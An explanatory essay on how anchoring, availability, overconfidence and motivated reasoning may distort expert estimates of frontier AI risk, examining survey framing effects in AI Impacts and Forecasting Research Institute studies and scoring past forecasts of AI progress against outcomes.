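# Cognitive biases in expert judgements of frontier AI risk, and structured elicitation as a remedy

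## Expert judgement of AI risk and four ways it goes wrong

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which can do tasks such as writing, programming and analysing data. Governments, companies and researchers want to know how likely these systems are to cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Past accidents provide little data, so most of the available estimates come from expert judgement, in which people who know the subject estimate how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be.

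Psychologists have studied the errors in such judgements since the early 1970s. A cognitive bias is an error that many people make in the same predictable direction. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), summarises the main findings for people who estimate the chances of a global catastrophe, including one caused by AI. Four biases are directly relevant to estimates of AI risk: anchoring, availability, overconfidence and motivated reasoning.

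Risk analysts have worked on remedies such as structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for drawing numerical judgements from experts, recording their reasons and combining their answers. In the Delphi method, a long-standing form of it, a panel gives estimates in rounds, and members see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. How much any such procedure could improve judgements of AI risk depends on which errors the experts are making.

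### Why the estimates rest on judgement

Safety engineers usually express a risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. In older industries, they can estimate the likelihood partly from accumulated operating experience. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed each stage of risk management and found much less evidence to draw on for AI. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and are not compatible with one another. For loss of human control over a system, they found no relevant historical data. Many safeguards are too new to have a sustained record of how well they work.

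Developers test their models heavily. But benchmarks, which score models on a standard set of tasks, measure what a model can do, not how often someone will use that ability to do damage or whether the victim's defences will hold. Scores can also shift with small changes in the wording of a prompt, and a new model may replace the tested one within months.

In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, a criminal group of moderate means attacks small firms with ransomware, using AI to harvest email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. To estimate the expected loss, someone has to judge how much more often each step succeeds with AI help. A coding benchmark provides some evidence about one step, but a person has to estimate the rest. Ziosi and colleagues accept that expert elicitation may be necessary where data are sparse, but say that its proper use and limits for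 frontier AI remain underexplored.

### Calibration

Experts mainly express uncertainty about an event as a probability, and uncertainty about a quantity as a probability range, which is a low and a high value with the chance that the truth lies between them. Experts are calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. A calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time, and events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

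Suppose that two experts each give 90% ranges for next year's best score on twenty benchmarks. The truth falls inside the first expert's ranges 18 times and inside the second's 11 times. The first expert is calibrated, but the second is overconfident, because their 90% ranges contained the truth only 55% of the time. If the misses were independent, a calibrated expert would have nine or more of them less than once in ten thousand tries. Four misses would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated expert would have at least that many about 13% of the time. In AI, however, the misses often would not be independent, because one year of unexpectedly fast progress could push the scores on every benchmark above the expert's ranges.

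Good calibration is also compatible with knowing very little. An expert can achieve it with ranges so wide that nobody can use them.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a number or starting point already in view. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

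Anchoring in general has replicated very well. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) ran the same classic experiments on 36 samples with 6,344 participants in all. Their anchoring test replaced the wheel with a figure that was clearly too high or too low for, say, the population of Chicago or the height of Mount Everest. The figure strongly affected the estimates participants then made. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 measured effects. On average, the groups with high and low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology, and it stayed large after a correction for unpublished null results.

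The same meta-analysis found that anchors from random numbers had a reduced effect or none, which gives reason to doubt the wheel experiment. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review of replications on the forum LessWrong, raises similar doubts about a related experiment in which students priced goods after considering the last two digits of their social security numbers. Two later attempts used dice rolled in full view of the participants instead, and the effect disappeared in both.

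The LessWrong review also contains an objection to calling anchoring a "bias". People who ask questions tend to pick sensible figures, so a number in a question usually carries some information, and someone who knows little about the quantity does well to move their estimate towards it. This fits the finding that anchors have the most effect on estimates of quantities people know least about. The objection is persuasive for AI, where the number is seldom random and may be the median of an earlier survey or a date that a company has announced. Moving an estimate some way towards such a figure is reasonable, and the error is in moving it too far.

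The evidence on whether experts are less prone to anchoring is mixed. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, a preprint, notes earlier studies in which experts showed less anchoring than novices, the same amount, or more. Its own two experiments found less, but the "experts" were participants trained for a perceptual task, not professionals with decades in a field. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, people who felt they knew more about a quantity also showed smaller anchoring effects. This offers little reassurance about questions on which nobody has much knowledge, such as the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

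### Availability

Availability is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The standard illustration in writing about risk is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, a study in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, how often people die of various causes. The participants overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, and they also exaggerated particular causes. Yudkowsky recounts that they judged accidents to kill as many people as disease, which killed about 16 times as many, and that a follow-up study found the errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers. Participants could not avoid the suspected sources of error even when Lichtenstein and colleagues told them to.

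This result has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for every replication and reanalysed the new data together with the old. The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all the datasets, but people reliably overestimated those causes only in the 1978 data. Together, the datasets gave evidence against such a distortion in people's estimates.

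An older demonstration has replicated better. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman showed that people think certain letters, such as R, are more common as the first letter of English words than as the third. The reverse is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a network for open research practices, lists one replication of the study, from 2016. It succeeded, with about 2,900 participants and a medium-sized effect. So people do sometimes judge frequency by ease of recall, but the further claim that vivid news coverage therefore distorts beliefs about danger now has weak support. Neither experiment tested professionals on their own subject.

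Even if availability affects judgements of AI risk, the direction of the effect is unclear. Yudkowsky argued that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because no one remembers an extinction. He also complained that journalists treated the *Terminator* films almost as historical precedent, which would presumably raise estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Overconfidence

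In risk estimates, overconfidence means giving ranges or probabilities that are more certain than one's record of being right warrants. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa measured it with general-knowledge questions, such as the size of American egg production. Their subjects gave 98% ranges, so about 2% of the true values should have fallen outside them. According to Yudkowsky's account, 42.6% did. Asking another group for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values hardly helped, as 38% of the true values still fell outside those limits. In a second experiment, subjects received their scores and a long explanation of calibration. Their miss rate fell from 34% to 19%, which was still more than nine times the expected 2%.

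Overconfidence has the broadest experimental support of the four errors. It was the overwhelming pattern in a 1982 review of 34 experiments. In one of the few exceptions, 24 people choosing between two job offers were underconfident. On average they gave a 66% probability to the offer they thought they were more likely to choose, and 23 of them chose it.

Experts are overconfident too, though the two studies that Yudkowsky cites for this have limits. In one, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges did. But there was only one embankment, and engineers who share textbooks and models can share a mistake, so the result is closer to one miss than to seven independent ones. The other study used physicians'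 estimates for 1,531 patients with a cough. Among the patients the physicians thought most likely to have pneumonia, they put the chance at 88% on average, but fewer than 20% had it. Overconfidence may not be the cause, because a doctor who fears missing a case of pneumonia has a reason to put the chance high.

Anchoring may partly explain why experts' ranges are too narrow. If an interviewer asks for a best guess before asking for limits, as in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the expert may start from that guess and adjust too little.

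### Motivated reasoning and the choice of remedy

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants or has a stake in. The social psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the classic statement of it in 1990, as a general account not centred on any single experiment. Kunda argued that people who want a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade an impartial audience, without noticing that their search for evidence is biased. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the double standard involved. People ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a welcome claim, but whether it compels them to believe an unwelcome one.

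The experiments that Yudkowsky reports were about politics. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disliked, and reading a balanced set of arguments moved their views further apart. Those who knew most about politics were more prone to this, since they had more material for counter-arguments. If the pattern carries over to technical fields, expertise does not protect against motivated reasoning and may make it worse.

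Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, built their review of the field on this difference. In their terms, a cognitive bias is a faulty mental process that leads a person away from the answer a formal rule would give. A motivational bias is a distortion, conscious or not, caused by how desirable an event, outcome or choice is to the person judging. They list anchoring, availability and overconfidence as cognitive biases. Their motivational biases include wishful thinking, excessive caution about harmful outcomes, and the shading of estimates to favour a preferred option. Studies of experts, including work on forecasts and on the cost of large projects, support the existence of wishful thinking. But they found "only anecdotal evidence" for the shading of estimates, which is the charge critics most often bring against people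 with a stake in a technology.

Cognitive and motivational biases call for different treatment. To counter anchoring, an analyst can use several experts who start from different numbers. Statistics and counterexamples help with availability. To reduce overconfidence, the analyst can ask for the extremes first, or name fixed values and ask how likely the truth is to exceed each one. These methods do little about an expert who wants a certain answer. For that, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend experts with opposed points of view, accountability, and hypothetical bets. For example, after an expert has named a median, the analyst asks which side of it the expert would rather bet on. Someone who thinks the chances are even should not care, but most experts have a strong preference, and the analyst can then persuade them to move the figure. Some cognitive biases disappear once an analyst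 explains the logic, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt judge anchoring, availability, overconfidence and all the motivational biases hard to correct.

### Why an error does not identify its cause

A wrong forecast does not by itself show which bias, if any, produced it. Suppose that in 2024 an expert gave a 10% chance that an AI system would pass some test by 2026, and one did. The expert may have stayed too close to an older survey, remembered past failed predictions too vividly, been overconfident, or been influenced by an employer's interest in making progress look slow. The expert may also have had no bias at all, because one in ten of the events to which a calibrated expert gives a 10% chance should happen.

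People who look back at old forecasts are also subject to hindsight bias. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real lawsuit, in which people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. With an explicit warning against hindsight, the figure was 56%.

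Yudkowsky ended the chapter by warning against using psychology as a weapon in argument: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" The chapter also gives an example from his own past, a forecast of a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025. By 2008 he considered it "complete gibberish". He could reject it before 2025 because his objection was that he had never had grounds for so narrow a range.

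Attributing an error to a particular bias requires a comparison. Researchers can test for anchoring by showing similar people different numbers before asking them the same question, and for availability by showing them different examples. Testing for overconfidence requires many answers from the same expert on matters that can be checked. Seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, can be used for this. Motivated reasoning is the hardest to isolate, because the obvious test is to compare people who would gain from a conclusion with people who would not, and in AI the two groups seldom have the same evidence. A developer's staff have a stake in their company's success, but they have also used models that outsiders have never seen.

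## Surveys of AI researchers, where the wording moves the answer

Some of the most widely discussed expert forecasts about AI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times. The organisers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question so they can measure how much the wording changes the answers. Such a change is called a framing effect. Anchoring can cause one if a version mentions a particular number. But respondents may also read the versions as different questions, in which case different answers may be reasonable.

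### Who answered

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran the survey in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580). *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published after October 2025, gives the results of the 2024 round.

Most of the figures in circulation come from the 2023 round. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could find who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They kept the invitation vague about the topic and offered $50. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the response rate was about 17% in 2022 and somewhat above 15% in 2016.

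With response rates this low, people who worry about AI could be over-represented. Grace's best evidence against a large distortion is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as everyone else, 5%. A skewed sample would have little effect on the comparisons between wordings, because respondents were assigned a wording at random.

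### Every task and every occupation

Wording had its largest effect on forecasts of when machines could replace human workers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked a different random group of 774 when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

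The 69-year gap is much larger than the shift in forecasts over a year of unusually fast progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The direction of the gap is also strange, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of the first three surveys and call it surprising. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, titled his discussion "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

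This may not be a bias, because the two groups may not have been answering the same question. Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when employers would actually use the machines, despite being told not to. Respondents also reached the question about all occupations only after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and naming a job they expected to be among the last to be automated.

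These differences could explain part of the gap, though the possibility of a major disruption of science could explain much of it only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. The series of jobs seems more important. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate has a vivid obstacle in mind, which would make this a case of availability bias. But the exercise may also have reminded people of real obstacles that the other group overlooked, in which case 2116 was a more considered answer than 2047. The survey cannot show which group was closer to the truth.

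Readers mostly hear about the date for tasks. Tom Adamczewski examined twenty articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. AI Impacts has contributed to this. The headline forecast in its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* left out the occupation answers, "biasedly" in the post's own word. A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also gives 2047 as the survey's result and mentions full automation among the limitations of such surveys.

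### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (or 40, for the question about all tasks). A difference in meaning can't explain any gap between the two sets of answers, because both formats ask for three points on the same probability curve. A person with settled beliefs would draw the same curve either way.

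Respondents gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities than when asked for years. The combined forecast put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away among those who named years, and 34 years away among those who named probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same gap in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. For the occupation of retail salesperson, the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for years put the 50% point at that date or earlier.

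Anchoring is one possible explanation. A person who reads "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" has just seen a scale that makes two decades look fairly soon. Another possible explanation is that asking for the year with a 90% chance presupposes that there is one. People who doubt that the event will ever happen can easily give low probabilities, but when asked for a year they have to write "never" or invent an enormous number. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. The date of 2047 therefore combines one group's answer of about 2040 with another's of about 2057.

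### From three answers to one date

To get a headline date from the raw answers, Grace and colleagues first fitted a continuous curve to each person's three points, giving that person's probability for every future year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times, with one adjustable number for shape and one for scale. For a respondent who gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, they chose the curve whose values q₁, q₂ and q₃ at the same times make (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)² as small as possible.

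This often works well. For example, the median answers about tasks from the group that named years were a 10% chance at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 90% at 50 years. A gamma curve that reaches 50% at 20 years can reach 10% just before year 5 and 90% at about year 53. But a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it cannot match every set of three points, and some of the fits are bad. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

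In the second step, Grace and colleagues pooled the forecasts by averaging everyone's probabilities for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful date, because a few people think the event will never happen. The analysts entered "never" as 100 million years, so the mean waiting time for a 50% chance of automating all occupations is about 784,000 years.

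Adamczewski wrote new software for the analysis and tried other choices at each step. He replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points. This hardly changed the pooled forecast, even though the gamma distribution had fit individual answers badly.

The method of pooling answers made more difference. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an event by 2050 at 5%, 20% and 95%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. If they put the chance by 2100 at 30%, 90% and 99%, the mean is 73% and the median is 90%. The median starts below the mean and ends above it, so using the median makes the group look more certain about the timing. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he compared. He used the median in his preferred analysis, but rated his confidence that it was an improvement as "very low".

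He also put the task and occupation answers together, with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two versions of one question. The table gives the years in which the pooled chance reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. (His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
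| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's reanalysis moves the headline date 26 years, from 2047 to 2073, using the same survey answers. Nearly all of this shift comes from including the answers about occupations. When he kept the two questions separate, his method and the original one gave very similar 50% dates. The effect of using the median appears later in the forecast. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either original forecast does, and averaging the two could not produce a date earlier than both.

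A single date also hides how far apart the respondents are. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter a chance above 60%. Some of this spread comes from respondents answering different versions of the question, not from disagreement among them. Adamczewski mentions that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

### The chance of extinction

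Estimates of extinction risk varied much less with the wording. In 2023, each respondent saw one of three versions of the question. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The second added a limit of 100 years. The third asked only about cases where this outcome resulted from human inability to control advanced AI systems. The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10% respectively, and the means were 16.2%, 14.4% and 19.4%.

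Some differences are expected. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, pointed out that the risk within 100 years need not equal the risk over all time. The 100-year risk should be no higher, and its mean estimate was a little lower.

But the same reasoning makes the result for loss of control odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction (someone could also use it deliberately to build a weapon), so this version of the question should have received lower answers than the basic version. Instead, its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. With 1,321 people answering the basic version and 661 answering this one, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the basic version and 10% for loss of control. Availability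 may again be part of the explanation, since naming a cause can make the outcome easier to imagine.

Nearly everyone also answered a question about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task. Respondents divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. It covers at least as much as extinction and disempowerment, but its mean was little more than half the 16.2% that people gave when asked about those outcomes alone. Having to make the numbers add up to 100 probably lowered the figure.

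In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace emphasises that every version of the question has had a median of at least 5%. She thinks this disproves the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, though she sees little reason to consider the forecasts highly reliable. Both points seem right, and only a much larger wording effect than any of these would make the concern disappear.

### Examples of rare events

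In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similarly large effect of question wording among the public. College graduates asked for a percentage gave a median chance of human extinction of 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million.

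The second figure is smaller than 5% (1 in 20) by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues likewise report that the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude.

The result looks like anchoring, but the experiment both added examples and changed the answer format. The examples may have led people to give tiny numbers, or the percentage format may have kept the first group from giving them, because few people think of writing 0.00001%. To separate these effects, the Institute would need one group that saw the examples and answered in percentages, and another that answered "1 in X" without examples. A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a forum post about the tournament, was interested in a version with common events as examples, such as the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. If estimates then went back up,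 the original examples would be the likely cause of the low numbers.

It is unknown whether AI researchers would react the same way. An employee of the Institute, replying on that forum, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace doubts that her respondents write 5% when they mean a tiny probability. She argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would put 0% or 1%. She also notes that many respondents gave 10% or more, and that those who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

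The point about whole numbers is good, but it applies only to people who have a tiny probability in mind and fail to write it down. If the graduates had no particular number in mind until the question suggested one, the percentage format had no true belief to distort, and the same could hold for a researcher who has never considered the matter. The comparison with people who have thought a lot about the risk is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who find the risk high have more reason to think about it. AI Impacts could settle much of this with little effort by giving the lightning example to a random part of its next sample. As Grace says, which set of answers was more accurate would still be a separate question.

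### A forecast of opinion reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead after experts have answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. In one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

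Each forecaster predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to what had happened, because no official statistic will record which one came true. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

The report at first presented these figures as the chances that experts gave to the two scenarios. A reader objected that a scenario only had to be the closest match, so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that everything in its description had happened. The Institute agreed to correct this. The reader then raised a more serious problem, which was that the panellists had predicted shares of a vote instead of giving probabilities. A predicted share does not show how likely the forecaster thinks an outcome is. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to see it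 as rapid, would answer 25% for the rapid scenario.

The Institute changed the report again to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This is harder to quote than a 23% chance of rapid progress, and readers cannot use it to work out what probability the experts would have given that scenario.

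## Forecasts of AI progress scored against what happened

The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades, and nobody can tell which wording gave the better answer until the event happens. But some forecasts about AI can now be checked. Most of them are about what AI systems would be able to do, not how much harm they would cause. They predicted too little progress more often than too much, with exceptions on a few measures and in the predictions of some company leaders.

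### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record of forecasting world events. According to Murphy and colleagues, most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The Institute gave participants incentives to argue persuasively as well as forecast accurately, because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

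By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three asked for the best score on a benchmark. The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

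| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these outcomes a probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The experts were closer, but this may only mean that they expect more progress than superforecasters do, whatever the technology. The same tendency made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that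 year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

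But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have scored well on those questions, because it would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

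Combining forecasts reduces the errors particular to each person, but not the errors everyone shares. Suppose each person's error has a private part, with variance σ², and a shared part, with variance τ². One person's forecast then has an error variance of σ² + τ², and the average of n people's forecasts has σ²/n + τ². With 169 people, the private part almost disappears, but the shared part is as large as before. A median behaves similarly. The superforecasters as a group gave Olympiad gold a probability of only 2.3%, so most of that error was probably shared.

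### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so later forecasters had an advantage. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the next year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, scored the 421 responses. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the group leaned towards expecting fast progress.

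| Measure | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
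| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though 20 points too low on Cybench. Some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a high score would suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. They were wrong about how companies would behave, which is a different mistake from underestimating the models.

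The overall median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly perfect only because many people answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which happened while the survey was open. The model scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, an earlier review of the same survey, this was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. OpenAI did so for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), model autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (30%). The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. The three median forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.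 But there were only three questions, and the outcomes depended on how OpenAI chose to rate its own products.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has made larger errors. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts, from November and December 2025, of the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

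A reader's comment on the Institute's post points out that these percentages represent very few problems. The set had 15, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Ability may therefore have risen less than the score did, but panellists had been forecasting the score.

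In spring 2026, the panel forecast a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In under three weeks, the measure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

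Panellists have changed their minds somewhat. In the same survey, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Over nine months, the experts' mean rating rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Superforecasters had expected slower progress than experts in 2022, but they now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030.

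In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared a wider range of forecasts with the outcomes. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, but the best score reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. As expected, AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

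Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has reason to welcome the conclusion that others underestimated the pace of progress. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But anyone can check the benchmark scores, and he says his own forecasts were too slow as well. He scored five of his formal forecasts, and the two that missed his stated ranges were both far too low.

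### Solving a famous mathematics problem

The most striking miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. The question gave as its example the Millennium Prize Problems, seven unsolved problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000 as the most important. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it on 20 November 2026 working with the company's Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) places the proof among dozens of other open problems that AI had recently helped to solve.

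The proof came 28 years before the median date, but a respondent who gives a 50% chance of a solution by 2054 does not rule out an earlier one. Suppose a respondent in December 2024 thought the chance was the same every year and would add up to 50% over 30 years. The chance of a solution within two years would then be 1 − 0.5^(2/30), or about 4.5%. This is a poor forecast, but one such event is weak evidence of overconfidence.

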